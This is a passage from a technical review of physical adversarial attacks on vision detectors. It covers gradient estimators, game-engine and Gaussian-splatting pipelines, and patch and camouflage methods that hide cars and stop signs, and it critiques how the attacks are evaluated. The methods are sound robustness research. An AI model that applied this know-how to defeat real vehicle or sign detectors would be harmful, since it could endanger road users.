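The layout of the texture map also limits what an attacker can do. Phute and colleagues found that CARLA's model of the Audi e-tron uses the same texels for the left and right sides, while the published attacks used a layout with separate texels for each side. On CARLA's layout, a texel's gradient is the sum of the gradients from both sides, so the attacker has to compromise between them. The published textures also become scrambled on CARLA's layout, so the team had to transfer the published layout to CARLA's model before they could test the textures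 fairly.

### Exact pictures forwards, approximate gradients backwards

An attacker can get gradients by drawing the vehicle in a second renderer, but the detector then receives that renderer's picture instead of the original engine's. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a straight-through estimator. The detector receives the exact picture from the engine or camera, and the program uses an approximation only to calculate the gradient. This technique is also called backward pass differentiable approximation in work on breaking defences that block gradients.

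If I is the exact picture and r_d is a differentiable approximation, the program gives the detector

r_d(T) + [I − r_d(T)].

The two copies of r_d cancel, so the detector receives I. The software treats the bracketed term as a constant when it calculates the gradient, so the gradient reaches the texture only through the first r_d.

On the shaded wall of the earlier example, the engine turns a texture value of 0.8 into a pixel of 0.24. Suppose r_d leaves the texture value at 0.8. The detector receives 0.8 + (0.24 − 0.8) = 0.24, the correct value. The estimated rate of change is 1, which is more than three times the true rate of 0.3 but has the right sign.

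Some attacks need only the sign of each gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, moves every value up or down by a fixed step according to that sign and keeps the total change within a set limit. With a limit of 8/255, no colour value moves by more than 8 levels on its 0–255 scale, which is hard for a person to notice.

#### The printout test

Xu and colleagues first tried the method in the six-image printing experiment described earlier, using an office laser printer and a handheld iPhone. Markers on the sheet let a program straighten the photograph and cut out the images. The ResNet-50 classifier labelled these images, and the program used the classifier's output to change the image files. To compute the gradient, the program treated each photographed pixel as if it were the matching pixel in the file.

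Every step of the attack needed a new sheet. The whole experiment, which included a one-step attack and comparisons without the estimator, took 113 printouts and 113 photographs. The classifier labelled five of the six unaltered images correctly, both as files and on paper. After a 12-step PGD attack, the number of correct labels was:

| Limit | Ordinary PGD, file | Ordinary PGD, printed | With estimator, file | With estimator, printed |
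|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

At 8/255, ordinary PGD fooled the classifier on every file, but printing removed much of the attack's effect, and the classifier labelled three of the printed images correctly. When the attack used the estimator, the classifier mislabelled all the printed images.

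These printed results are physical measurements, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The test used one photograph per sheet and the same printer and phone as the optimisation. A different phone or a dimmer room might restore some of the correct labels. The researchers suggest combining the estimator with EOT, which would prepare the pattern for such changes but require many more photographs at each step.

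Xu and colleagues argue that the estimated sign is always right, because making a pixel brighter in the file also makes it brighter in the photograph. That holds only when the program correctly matches the pixels in the file to those in the photograph. They acknowledge that some photographs were badly cropped and that a shift of even one pixel breaks the assumption.

#### The CARLA test

The paper's other experiment was entirely simulated, although the title includes the words "physical world". The team recreated 20 scenes from one of the GARD evaluations, each with a rectangular panel that an attacker could cover. They rendered the patches in CARLA, whereas the GARD evaluators had pasted them into finished images.

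CARLA rendered the exact image. The team needed only a perspective transform that put the flat patch in the right position to compute the gradient. The transform did not model lighting, weather or objects in front of the patch.

They measured AP50, the average precision when a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half (the shared area divided by the combined area). The starting pattern was a piece of city art from CARLA's own files. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN trained on CARLA images, scored as follows:

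| Patch | AP50 |
|---|---|
| No patch | 44.81% |
| City art, unaltered | 43.29% |
| Estimator, limit 2/255 | 33.20% |
| Estimator, limit 4/255 | 17.12% |
| Estimator, limit 8/255 | 4.22% |
| Estimator, no limit | 0.00% |
| No estimator, no limit | 38.73% |

A patch optimised without the estimator reduced the score less than a barely visible change of 2/255 optimised with it, even though the patch could use any colours. This is good evidence that an attack designed without the engine's images can greatly understate what an attacker could do inside that engine.

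The patch also affected objects that it did not cover. At 8/255, false detections rose from 15 to 110 and missed objects from 306 to 436. The detector was already weak, since it missed most of these objects before the attack.

These patches were designed and tested in CARLA, like the shirt pattern by Cornelius and colleagues. But the patches were also tested in the same scenes used to design them, so the 0% and 4.22% scores may not hold from another camera position, even in CARLA.

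### Unreal Engine for pictures, Mitsuba for gradients

Xu and colleagues suggested extending their method to three-dimensional objects by replacing the perspective transform with a differentiable renderer. In *UnDREAM*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind. Unreal Engine 5 renders the scene, and Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer that traces the paths of light rays, supplies the gradient.

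The user first prepares a sequence in Unreal Engine with a moving camera, an object and a background. For each frame, a script creates a matching Mitsuba scene with the object and camera in the same positions. The two programs use different coordinate systems, so the script has to swap axes and convert rotations and units. The attack then repeats this loop:

1. Unreal Engine renders the frames with the current texture.
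2. The detector processes the frames, and the program calculates the loss.
3. The program calculates how the loss depends on each pixel.
4. Mitsuba converts those pixel gradients into changes to the texture.
5. Unreal Engine loads the new texture and renders the frames again.

To apply the chain rule, the program evaluates ∂L/∂I at the image from Unreal Engine and takes ∂I/∂T from Mitsuba. Phute, Hull and colleagues say that switching attack algorithms requires changing only the line of code that updates the texture.

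They demonstrated the system on a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella, in a park and a city, with the detector DETR. The October 2025 version of the paper reports that mean average precision fell from 100% to 6.9% in a park scene with a person. This was for Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with no effective limit on the colours. Another version of the paper gives weaker results:

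| Limit on each colour value (of 255) | PGD, mAP | Auto-PGD, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 45.3% | 40.2% |
| 100 | 45.0% | 32.8% |
| 200 | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| 255 (no effective limit) | 14.3% | 15.8% |

The difference between 6.9% and 15.8% for what appears to be the same attack suggests that the exact score depends on details of the setup. Both versions still support the conclusion that gradients from Mitsuba are good enough to produce strong attacks in Unreal Engine. Most of the effect at the higher limits comes from very visible changes, since a limit of 200 lets a nearly black point become almost white.

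Phute, Hull and colleagues also found that the optimisation mainly changed the parts of the texture that the camera could see. On a sphere filmed from one side, the back kept roughly its original pattern. An attacker who wants the pattern to work from every side therefore has to show every side in the sequence. For very large objects such as cars, the system can repeat the texture across the surface, but this brings back the restriction of the earlier mosaics.

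### When the two renderers disagree

A Mitsuba scene can differ from the Unreal scene even when the object is in the right place, because the conversion steps that the paper describes copy the positions of the camera and the object but not the sun, fog or rain. The paper suggests checking the conversion by rendering the object in plain white in Mitsuba. This would expose a large error in size or position, but a small error in the camera's angle would be easier to miss.

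Brightness errors can be harmless in a single frame, where they change the size of the gradient and leave its sign alone. They are more serious when the program averages over several frames. Suppose a texel appears in one shaded frame, where it receives 0.3 of full light, and in one sunny frame, where it receives full light. In the shaded frame the detector's confidence rises by 0.2 per unit of pixel brightness, and in the sunny frame it falls by 0.1. The true total is

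0.3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = −0.04,

so the attacker should make the texel brighter to lower the detector's confidence. If the second renderer lights both frames fully, it gives 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1 instead, and the program makes the texel darker. EOT depends on this kind of average, so the argument that only the sign matters becomes weaker as the sample of conditions grows.

Objects in front of the pattern cause a different error. If a tree covers part of a patch and the second renderer doesn't include the tree, the program assigns the gradient of the tree's pixels to the hidden texels. The resulting changes have no effect in that frame, but they could weaken the attack in another frame where those texels are visible.

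Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, measured what can happen when two renderers differ. They optimised textures for ten household objects in PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer with a simple lighting model. They then loaded the textures into the game engine Unity, which also represents properties such as how metallic or smooth a surface is. Two image classifiers labelled each object from 60 views. The team measured the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, so 1 means that the classifier lost all its correct answers:

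| Limit (colours from 0 to 1) | MobileNetV2, PyTorch3D | MobileNetV2, Unity | InceptionV3, PyTorch3D | InceptionV3, Unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

The attacks almost always succeeded in the renderer that produced them but were much weaker in Unity. Raising the limit on change from 0.10 to 0.50 hardly helped in Unity. Results also varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. One texture removed every correct answer in Unity, while another slightly improved InceptionV3's accuracy.

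Meloni and colleagues did use Unity during the design stage, to calculate which pixels in its pictures most influenced the classifier. They then used these pixels to restrict which parts of the texture the attack could change. The attack itself still reduced accuracy on PyTorch3D's pictures. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about designing a pattern in one renderer and testing it in another than about the straight-through estimator, which checks progress on the engine's picture at every step.

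According to its published algorithm, *UnDREAM* also belongs with the methods that use a straight-through estimator, since the detector processes Unreal's frames. The same group's later system, *ALLUDE*, apparently works differently. In its supplementary material, Phute and colleagues describe a loop in which Mitsuba renders the frames and the detector's loss is computed from them. Unreal Engine receives the texture afterwards. If the code follows this description, the optimisation lowers the detector's score on Mitsuba's renders, and differences in lighting or materials can weaken the attack in Unreal Engine.

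Testing the finished pattern in the approximate renderer can make the attack look stronger than it would be in the engine, as Meloni's results show. A test in the engine measures that pattern accurately for that engine, but poor gradients may have kept the program from finding a more effective one. A high detection score after such an attack is therefore weak evidence that the detector is robust. The same problem arose in digital attacks, where several defences that block gradients failed once attackers used an approximation in the backward pass.

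A researcher can test the gradients directly by changing a small part of the texture in the engine and comparing the measured change in the loss with the predicted one. For the texel in the first example, the gradient predicts that darkening it by 0.1 will lower the detector's confidence by 0.0033. If the confidence falls by 0.001 in the engine, the gradient has the right direction but the wrong size, which PGD can tolerate. If the confidence rises, the program is adjusting that texel in the wrong direction. A single texel usually has too small an effect to measure reliably, so it would be better to change a patch of several hundred texels and repeat the check in sun, in shade and from more than one side.

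## Testing in scenes reconstructed from photographs

Better gradients make an attack stronger inside a game engine, but the engine's streets are still invented. Suppose a city wants to know whether a sticker on a particular stop sign could keep approaching cars from detecting the sign. A detector's output can depend on the junction's hedge, the advertisement behind the sign and the bend from which drivers first see it, none of which are in CARLA's towns. Photographs of the junction show these details, but only from the positions where they were taken.

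Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, argue that a useful test needs both a real place and control over the camera. They get both from 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), which fits a model of coloured, semi-transparent blobs to a set of photographs and can then render the scene from new camera positions. Other researchers use 3DGS to design adversarial camouflage, but without restrictions it can produce patterns that are impossible to print.

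### From photographs to blobs

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which needs photographs of a static scene. Standard software matches features between the photographs to work out where each camera was and to produce a sparse set of points in space. The program puts a blob at each point, then repeatedly renders the scene from the position of one photograph and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference between the render and the photograph. Every 100 steps, it copies or splits blobs where detail is missing and deletes those that are almost transparent.

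Each blob is densest at its centre and fades outwards as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. The program adjusts 59 numbers per blob:

| Property | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position | 3 |
| Size along three axes | 3 |
| Rotation | 4 |
| Opacity | 1 |
| Colour, including how it changes with the viewing direction | 48 |

A scene in the original experiments took between one and five million blobs. To compute a pixel, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back:

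C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, which is lower near the blob's edge. The remaining factors give the share of light that gets past the blobs in front. Suppose three blobs lie behind a pixel, with brightnesses, from front to back, of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 and opacities of 0.6, 0.5 and 1. The first contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It lets 40% of the light behind it through, so the second contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. Together the first two let 20% through, so the third contributes 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.10. The pixel's brightness is the sum, 0.62.

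The formula also gives the gradient that Unreal Engine doesn't provide. Raising the first blob's brightness by 0.1 raises the pixel's brightness by 0.06, and raising the third blob's by 0.1 raises it by 0.02. An attacker can therefore calculate how changes to the blobs' colours would affect a detector's output without using a second renderer.

Fitting a real scene took Kerbl and colleagues 35 to 45 minutes on one graphics card, after which the program rendered more than 130 frames a second. They measured image quality by withholding every eighth photograph and trying to reproduce it. A withheld photograph usually has neighbours that the program did use, so a good score doesn't guarantee an accurate picture from a viewpoint much further from those photographs. Kerbl and colleagues also warn that if the photographs miss some directions, the fitted base colours can be completely wrong. A test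 that views a sign from the left therefore needs photographs taken from that side.

### A different pattern for each camera

Real surfaces look different from different sides, for example when a highlight slides across a car's bonnet as someone walks past. 3DGS records this with spherical harmonics, a set of smooth functions of direction. The simplest version that varies with direction amounts to

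c(d) = k₀ + k₁ · d,

where d is the direction from which the camera sees the blob, k₀ is the base colour and k₁ describes how the colour changes with direction. With a base brightness of 0.5 and a change of 0.3 towards the left, the blob has a brightness of 0.8 from the left and 0.2 from the right. The full method adds more terms, so the colour can vary in more complicated ways.

An attacker who optimises these numbers can make the same spot look different to each camera. Suppose a light stripe on the car door fools the detector from the left and a dark stripe in the same place fools it from the right. The blobs can be light for the left camera and dark for the right one, so the attack succeeds in both renders. A painted stripe would need a single shade for both views. Glossy paint does change with the viewing angle, but an ordinary printed sticker cannot show a separately chosen pattern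 to each camera.

*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes objects look different from different directions. It takes finished 3DGS scenes, uses an image generator to edit about 25 views from chosen directions, and refits the blobs so that the edits appear only from those directions. One car looked normal from the ground and like grass from above. Across six detectors, the edit hid the car in 333 of the 509 cases (65%) in which a detector had found it before. The attack succeeded in 59% of cases with a stop sign that looked like a clock from the chosen directions. The paper presents the method as a way to tamper with a scene file that other people download, and does not test printed objects. The car can fool detectors in a renderer, but paint could not reproduce its appearance on a real car.

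The same thing can happen by accident when the aim is a real paint scheme. In *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe their method, PGA, as the first physical attack built on 3DGS. They found that camouflage optimised with ordinary 3DGS changed from view to view, only partly because individual blobs changed colour. The blobs don't all lie exactly on the car's surface, so a red blob slightly in front of a blue one can hide it from some positions but not others. This changes the pattern even when each blob keeps a single colour.

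PGA restricts the blobs to prevent this. It also alters the background pixels before each update of the camouflage to make the car easier to detect, which should eliminate patterns that work only against favorable backgrounds. However, PGA keeps the lighting from the original photographs, so a pattern optimized on photographs from an overcast afternoon isn't prepared for low sun.

### Separating the paint from the light

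In March 2026, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, presented a successor that gives each blob a description of its material instead of a colour for each direction. The description consists of the albedo (the surface's own colour, without any light on it), the roughness, how metallic the surface is and which way it faces. The program then calculates the light that reaches the camera with the standard rendering equation:

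L_o = ∫ f_r L_i (ω_i · n) dω_i

L_i is the light arriving from direction ω_i, n is the direction the surface faces, and f_r is the material's reflectance function, described earlier. The integral adds up the light from every direction above the surface. For a matte surface, the result is albedo times incoming light, as in the shaded-wall example, where 0.8 × 0.3 gave 0.24.

The attack changes only the albedo. Each blob has one albedo for all directions, so its paint can't be light for one camera and dark for another, although highlights still move as they should. The program relights the car by swapping the environment map, a picture of the light arriving from every direction.

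Photographs alone don't determine how much of a pixel's brightness comes from the paint and how much from the light. A pixel of 0.24 could show light paint in shade (reflectance 0.8 × light 0.3) or dark paint in full sun (0.24 × 1). Both explanations reproduce the photograph, but in full sun the first surface would have a brightness of 0.8 and the second 0.24. Views from many sides help distinguish them. When the team tried to separate materials from light across a whole outdoor scene, the reconstruction failed because too few photographs covered the scene's outer parts.

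R-PGA therefore reconstructs only the car. For the background, an image-translation model generates a relit street from the original photograph and the new lighting. R-PGA trains this model on 21,600 pairs of images from CARLA, covering 18 vehicle models and five weather conditions. The paper criticises earlier attacks for relying on CARLA's simplified world, but its own background model learned from CARLA how dusk and harsh sun change a scene's appearance.

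#### Looking for the conditions where the attack fails

Expectation over transformation (EOT) minimises the average loss, so a pattern can have a low average loss even if it fails every time from one side. R-PGA is intended to correct this by sampling difficult conditions more often. It divides the camera's elevation angle, its direction around the car, its distance and the lighting into bins, and keeps a difficulty score for each combination. After the program renders a combination, it replaces the score with the average of the old score and the new loss, where a high loss means that the detector still found the car. It then samples combination i with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ), where sᵢ is the score and τ controls how strongly the sampling favours hard cases. Every score starts at 10, so early sampling covers the whole range.

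With τ = 1, the value the team used, the method samples a combination with a score of 1 e ≈ 2.7 times as often as one with a score of 0. The loss for one image is a detection confidence, which normally lies between 0 and 1. If the code uses this loss without rescaling, the method eventually samples the hardest conditions at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest, a mild preference for hard cases that is far from a search for the single worst one.

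The paper also proves that this kind of sampling reduces a smooth upper bound on the worst loss. The proof assumes that the current loss is known for every condition, but the scores are running averages that include losses from earlier versions of the texture. The result therefore holds only approximately for the algorithm the team ran.

### What R-PGA achieved in CARLA and on a model car

For the main digital test, Lou and colleagues loaded each finished camouflage into CARLA and photographed the car in six weather conditions, from four distances between 5 and 20 metres, at ten height angles and from 18 directions. That makes 4,320 images for each method. To treat rival methods fairly, they also reconstructed R-PGA's car from CARLA images, although the method accepts real photographs. They designed every camouflage against YOLOv3 and tried it on five other detectors as well. The scores are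 average precision on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Camouflage | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | PVT | Mean of six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.571 | 0.731 | 0.630 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.404 | 0.140 |
| PGA | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.338 | 0.157 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.252 | 0.068 |

RAUCA-E2E, a later version of RAUCA, has the lowest mean score of the methods that don't use 3DGS. The means here are calculated from the six individual scores because some of the paper's printed averages don't match them. R-PGA ranks first in two of the paper's tables, but those tables assign several of the same YOLOv3 scores to different methods, so the order of the other methods is uncertain.

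Removing any one of three parts of the system worsened the result. The mean rose from 0.068 to 0.126 without the separation of paint and light, to 0.107 without the generated backgrounds, and to 0.097 without the difficulty scores. Relighting therefore helped most in this test, which varied the weather.

These results are good evidence that a pattern designed in a 3DGS reconstruction can still work when moved to a game engine, a move that considerably weakened Meloni and colleagues' textures. They don't support the paper's larger claim that reconstructing reality works better than simulating it, because the reconstructed car, the background model's training images and the test images all came from the CARLA simulator.

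R-PGA's camouflage, which nearly hid the car from a 2018 detector, was also much less effective against two stronger detectors. It lowered DINO's score from 0.90 to 0.74 and that of GLIP, which takes text descriptions of the objects to find, from 0.94 to 0.67, so both still detected the car most of the time.

The physical test used a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5 covered with printed stickers. The team photographed it from all sides at distances of 20 to 50 centimetres, which correspond to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-size car. They used three levels of light and took about 1,200 photographs for each camouflage. YOLOv3 was the only detector:

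| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

R-PGA was again the strongest attack at every level of light. Lighting made a large difference for GCAC, a camouflage method from 2025, which came close to the best methods in normal light but mostly failed in low light.

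The paper reports that R-PGA beat RAUCA-E2E, which it names as the best competitor, by 6.1 points in the test on a real object. But ACTIVE, the camouflage by Suryanto and colleagues, has a better average than RAUCA-E2E in the paper's own results, so the lead is 4.4 points. R-PGA's lead over ACTIVE was much larger in CARLA, at least 17 points on the same detector.

The physical comparison omits PGA, so it can't show how much relighting helps on a printed object. The camera also looked down at the model from 30 or 60 degrees above the horizontal, so the test leaves out the much lower viewing angle from a car following behind.

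### Moving the camera around a fixed patch

Yuan and Zhang use reconstruction only for testing. Someone designs a flat patch with an existing method for one photograph, called the anchor view, and the patch then stays the same. AdvScene measures where it still works. If S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds under conditions θ and 0 when it fails, the patch's operational envelope is

E = { θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1 }.

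Θ is the set of conditions under test, such as the camera's distance, direction, tilt and zoom. For example, the envelope of a patch on a stop sign might include every camera position within 4 metres and 20 degrees of the anchor, plus a few isolated positions elsewhere. A single success rate for all of Θ would not show that shape.

#### Putting the patch into the reconstruction

The reconstruction comes from photographs without the patch, and the attack provides just one picture with it. Many arrangements of blobs would reproduce that picture. Some would look right from the anchor view and turn out, from the side, to be a coloured cloud floating in front of the sign. Yuan and Zhang's embedding procedure rules these out in four steps:

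1. It finds the existing blobs on the part of the surface that the patch will cover. It may change their colour and opacity but not their position or shape.
2. It adds many small blobs to carry the fine detail of the pattern. To place them, it estimates the depth of the visible front surface, fits a flat plane to it and puts the blobs where the camera's lines of sight meet that plane.
3. It adjusts the blobs until the render matches the patched picture inside the patch and the clean scene outside it.
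4. It renders other views and penalises changes outside the area where the patch should appear. Limits on movement keep the new blobs close to the surface.

Without the added blobs, the error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333, so the blobs that had reproduced a plain sign couldn't reproduce an adversarial pattern. Without the limits on movement, the error from the anchor view fell slightly, from 0.127 to 0.115, but the depth error from other views rose from 0.124 to 0.135. This is a small-scale version of the floating-cloud problem, in which the object fits one picture better but its shape becomes less accurate.

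None of these steps directly checks the patch's colours from other directions, because the anchor view is the only picture of the patch. Real photographs are therefore needed to test whether the embedded patch looks as paper would when the camera moves.

#### Comparing renders with photographs

Yuan and Zhang made that comparison with seven objects, taking an average of about 305 images of each. Three were road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), and the other four were a binder, a book, a laptop and an envelope. They reconstructed each scene without a patch, designed a patch to make an image classifier output a chosen wrong label, and embedded it in the reconstruction. They also printed the patch, stuck it on the object and photographed it from many positions. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from the same position.

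They then repeated the renders with an overlay, which transforms the flat patch to suit each view and pastes it onto the clean render. The same classifier, a Vision Transformer, judged all three sets. The success rates were:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
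| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

In the third row, which covers views from close up and far to the side, the printed patch almost never worked. AdvScene predicted that it never would, while the overlay predicted success in three cases out of five. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay keeps the patch's face-on appearance, which a real sheet of paper loses when seen from the side.

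A careful perspective correction would also narrow the patch, as in the earlier example of a patch turned by 60 degrees, so a better overlay might not have failed so badly. The angle can't be the whole explanation either, because at the same angles but from 1 to 3 metres, the printed patch succeeded in 66.89% of photographs, its best result. The close group must contain at least 500 photographs to give a rate of 0.19%, but they may show only one or two of the seven objects.

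Yuan and Zhang summarise the agreement with a measure they call consistency:

consistency = 1 − |rendered success rate − physical success rate|

AdvScene's consistency score is 99.30%, based on overall rates of 45.96% and 45.26%, and the overlay's is 93.54%. Both scores compare averages, in which opposite errors cancel. For example, a printed patch might succeed in 60% of near views and 20% of far ones, while a simulator predicts 40% for both. With equal numbers of near and far views, both averages are 40% and the consistency is 100%, although the simulator is wrong by 20 points at both distances.

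Calculating consistency separately for each row of the table removes some of this cancellation. The unweighted mean of the eight row values is 93.7% for AdvScene and 81.0% for the overlay. AdvScene's average error per row is therefore 6.3 points, nine times the 0.7 points implied by the headline figure. AdvScene still does better than the overlay, and by a clearer margin, since the overlay's average error is 19 points.

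The plain mean weights every row equally. The paper doesn't report how many photographs each row contains, but the distant rows probably contain few. With equal weights, AdvScene's overall success rate would be 3.9 points too high instead of 0.7.

Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene predicted 42.17% where the photographs gave 24.70%, and 34.79% where they gave 20.24%. It overestimated the attack's effect by 17 and 15 points. The overlay was closer, underestimating it by 11 and 12 points. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction and camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. They treat the distant results as unreliable and base their later conclusions on near and medium distances.

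Even within one row, the renders and photographs could succeed from different positions. Two unrelated sets of results with the same overall success rates as AdvScene and the photographs would agree on only about 50% of individual images, yet still score 99.30%. AdvScene's renders agree with the photographs more often than that, at least in the close side views, where both success rates are almost zero. Because every render has a matching photograph, the team could have reported how often each pair gave the same result. That figure would show whether the attack succeeds from the same positions in both, as well as about equally often.

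### Household objects and road signs

Yuan and Zhang tested patches in 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of photographs taken around everyday objects, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's recordings of real drives. By default, the patch covered 20% of the object. They varied nine camera settings: three for direction, three for position relative to the object, and three for zoom and image centring. Each setting took 91 values, with three small random variations of each value, which gives 2,457 views per scene.

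The experiment changed the nine settings one at a time, so it shows how far a camera can move back, or how far sideways, before the attack fails. It gives much less information about a camera that does both at once, as a camera on a car constantly does when driving past a sign.

In CO3D, patches meant to produce a chosen wrong label worked best near the anchor view and lost much of their effect as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera sideways mattered little, because it rotates the patch in the image without shrinking it. Patches that only had to suppress the correct label, or hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range of views. For these attacks, the team subtracted the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one. If a detector misses a distant object in 30% of views without the patch and 50% with it, the patch's measured effect is 20 percentage points.

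One experiment supports testing in a particular place. The team designed a patch for an object in one CO3D scene and put it on another object of the same kind, such as a different book, in a different scene. The chosen wrong label then appeared hardly more often than with no patch. The object and its surroundings both changed, so either could be responsible, and attacks with an easier goal may transfer better. Still, success in one scene poorly predicted success in another, even though both were real scenes with the same kind of object.

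The team also compared ways of preparing a patch. Without EOT, patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Optimising over four mildly altered copies of the image at each step helped slightly. Using eight copies, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and larger changes in scale, helped a great deal. Sixteen copies with still stronger changes gave no consistent further improvement. Geometric changes provided most of the benefit. Preparing the patch only for blur and noise, or only for a poor camera, had almost no effect. Penalising unprintable colours also made little difference.

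AdvScene's design partly explains these results. It changes the geometry of the view but doesn't model printing, motion blur or changing light, so techniques for handling those problems, such as a penalty on unprintable colours, are unlikely to help in its tests.

In the Waymo road scenes, patches were meant to hide signs from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The patches lost their effect faster as the view changed than they did in CO3D, and the loss depended on which way the camera moved. A roadside sign stands to one side of the car, so the camera sees it more directly when moving one way and at a sharper angle when moving the other. The two detectors also failed in different regions of viewpoints, so a patch that fools both equally well from the anchor view may affect them very differently over the rest of the approach.

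The Waymo results depend most on AdvScene and have the least support from physical tests. The seven-object comparison used one classifier and one kind of attack, while the Waymo experiment used detectors and a different attack. The paper gives the Waymo distances only as multiples of the anchor distance, but a car's camera normally sees a roadside sign from well over 3 metres, where AdvScene's predictions were too high for the small objects. A sign is larger than most of those objects and stays sharp at greater distances, so the error may begin further away.

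The method also covers only flat patches in mostly static scenes, under the lighting in the original photographs. R-PGA can change the light on a car but has to generate the street behind it. For the city's stop sign, the most useful next step would be to print one patch, photograph the sign from 5 to 30 metres and run the detector on each photograph and its matching render.

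## Choosing test conditions and scoring an attack

Drivers see signs from different distances and lanes, at dusk and in rain, and their cars run different detectors. Photographing one sign from 5 to 30 metres tests only the effect of distance. A simulator can reproduce all of these conditions, but researchers still have to choose which ones to test and how to turn thousands of detector outputs into a score. The same adversarial pattern can look strong or weak depending on those choices.

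### Sampling the conditions

Anything a test varies is a factor, and the values it takes are its levels. The usual factors are the object, its distance and angle from the camera, the camera's path, the light, the weather and the victim model. A full grid covers every combination of levels. For each attack in their CARLA benchmark, Lian and colleagues rendered three objects in ten kinds of weather, from two heights, eight directions and five distances, at three places on the map:

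3 × 10 × 2 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 7,200 images.

A grid can show how factors combine, for example whether rain matters only at long range. But adding one more factor with four levels would quadruple the total to 28,800. Changing one factor at a time, as Yuan and Zhang did to map a patch's operational envelope, takes far fewer images but doesn't show these combined effects.

Another option is to draw combinations at random. Suppose there are three kinds of weather, three camera paths and three detectors, which makes 27 combinations, and a researcher has time for three tests. If she draws each test independently, the chance that all three kinds of weather appear is 6 in 27, or 22%. Latin hypercube sampling removes this element of luck by using every level equally often. She lists the levels of each factor, shuffles each list separately and reads across the rows:

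| Test | Weather | Camera path | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Orbit | C |
| 2 | Rain | Fixed | B |
| 3 | Fog | Flyover | A |

In this sample, fog occurs only with the flyover and detector A. If the attack fails in test 3, she can't tell which of the three caused the failure. With nine tests, each level would appear three times, combined with more varied levels of the other factors, and she could begin to compare the average result in fog with the average in clear weather. She could still miss an effect that appears only when fog and a flyover occur together.

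Grids and Latin hypercube samples normally give every level equal weight, but conditions on real roads aren't equally common, so a success rate means little without the list of conditions it was averaged over. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time in clear weather and 20% of the time in either rain or fog, its average over the three is 40%. In a town where the weather is clear nine days in ten, the average would be 74%.

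### When the detector already misses the object

The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of frames in which the attack achieves its aim, such as making a detector miss a car. The detector may have missed the car in some of those frames even without the attack. Testers can check this in a simulator by rendering the same frames with the car's normal paint.

Suppose the detector misses the normal car in 30 of 100 frames and the camouflaged car in 65. The attack success rate (ASR) is 65%. Subtracting the failures without the attack, as Yuan and Zhang did, gives an attack gain of 35 percentage points.

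Lian and colleagues calculate ASR differently, as the relative drop in a detection score M:

ASR = 1 − M_attack / M_clean.

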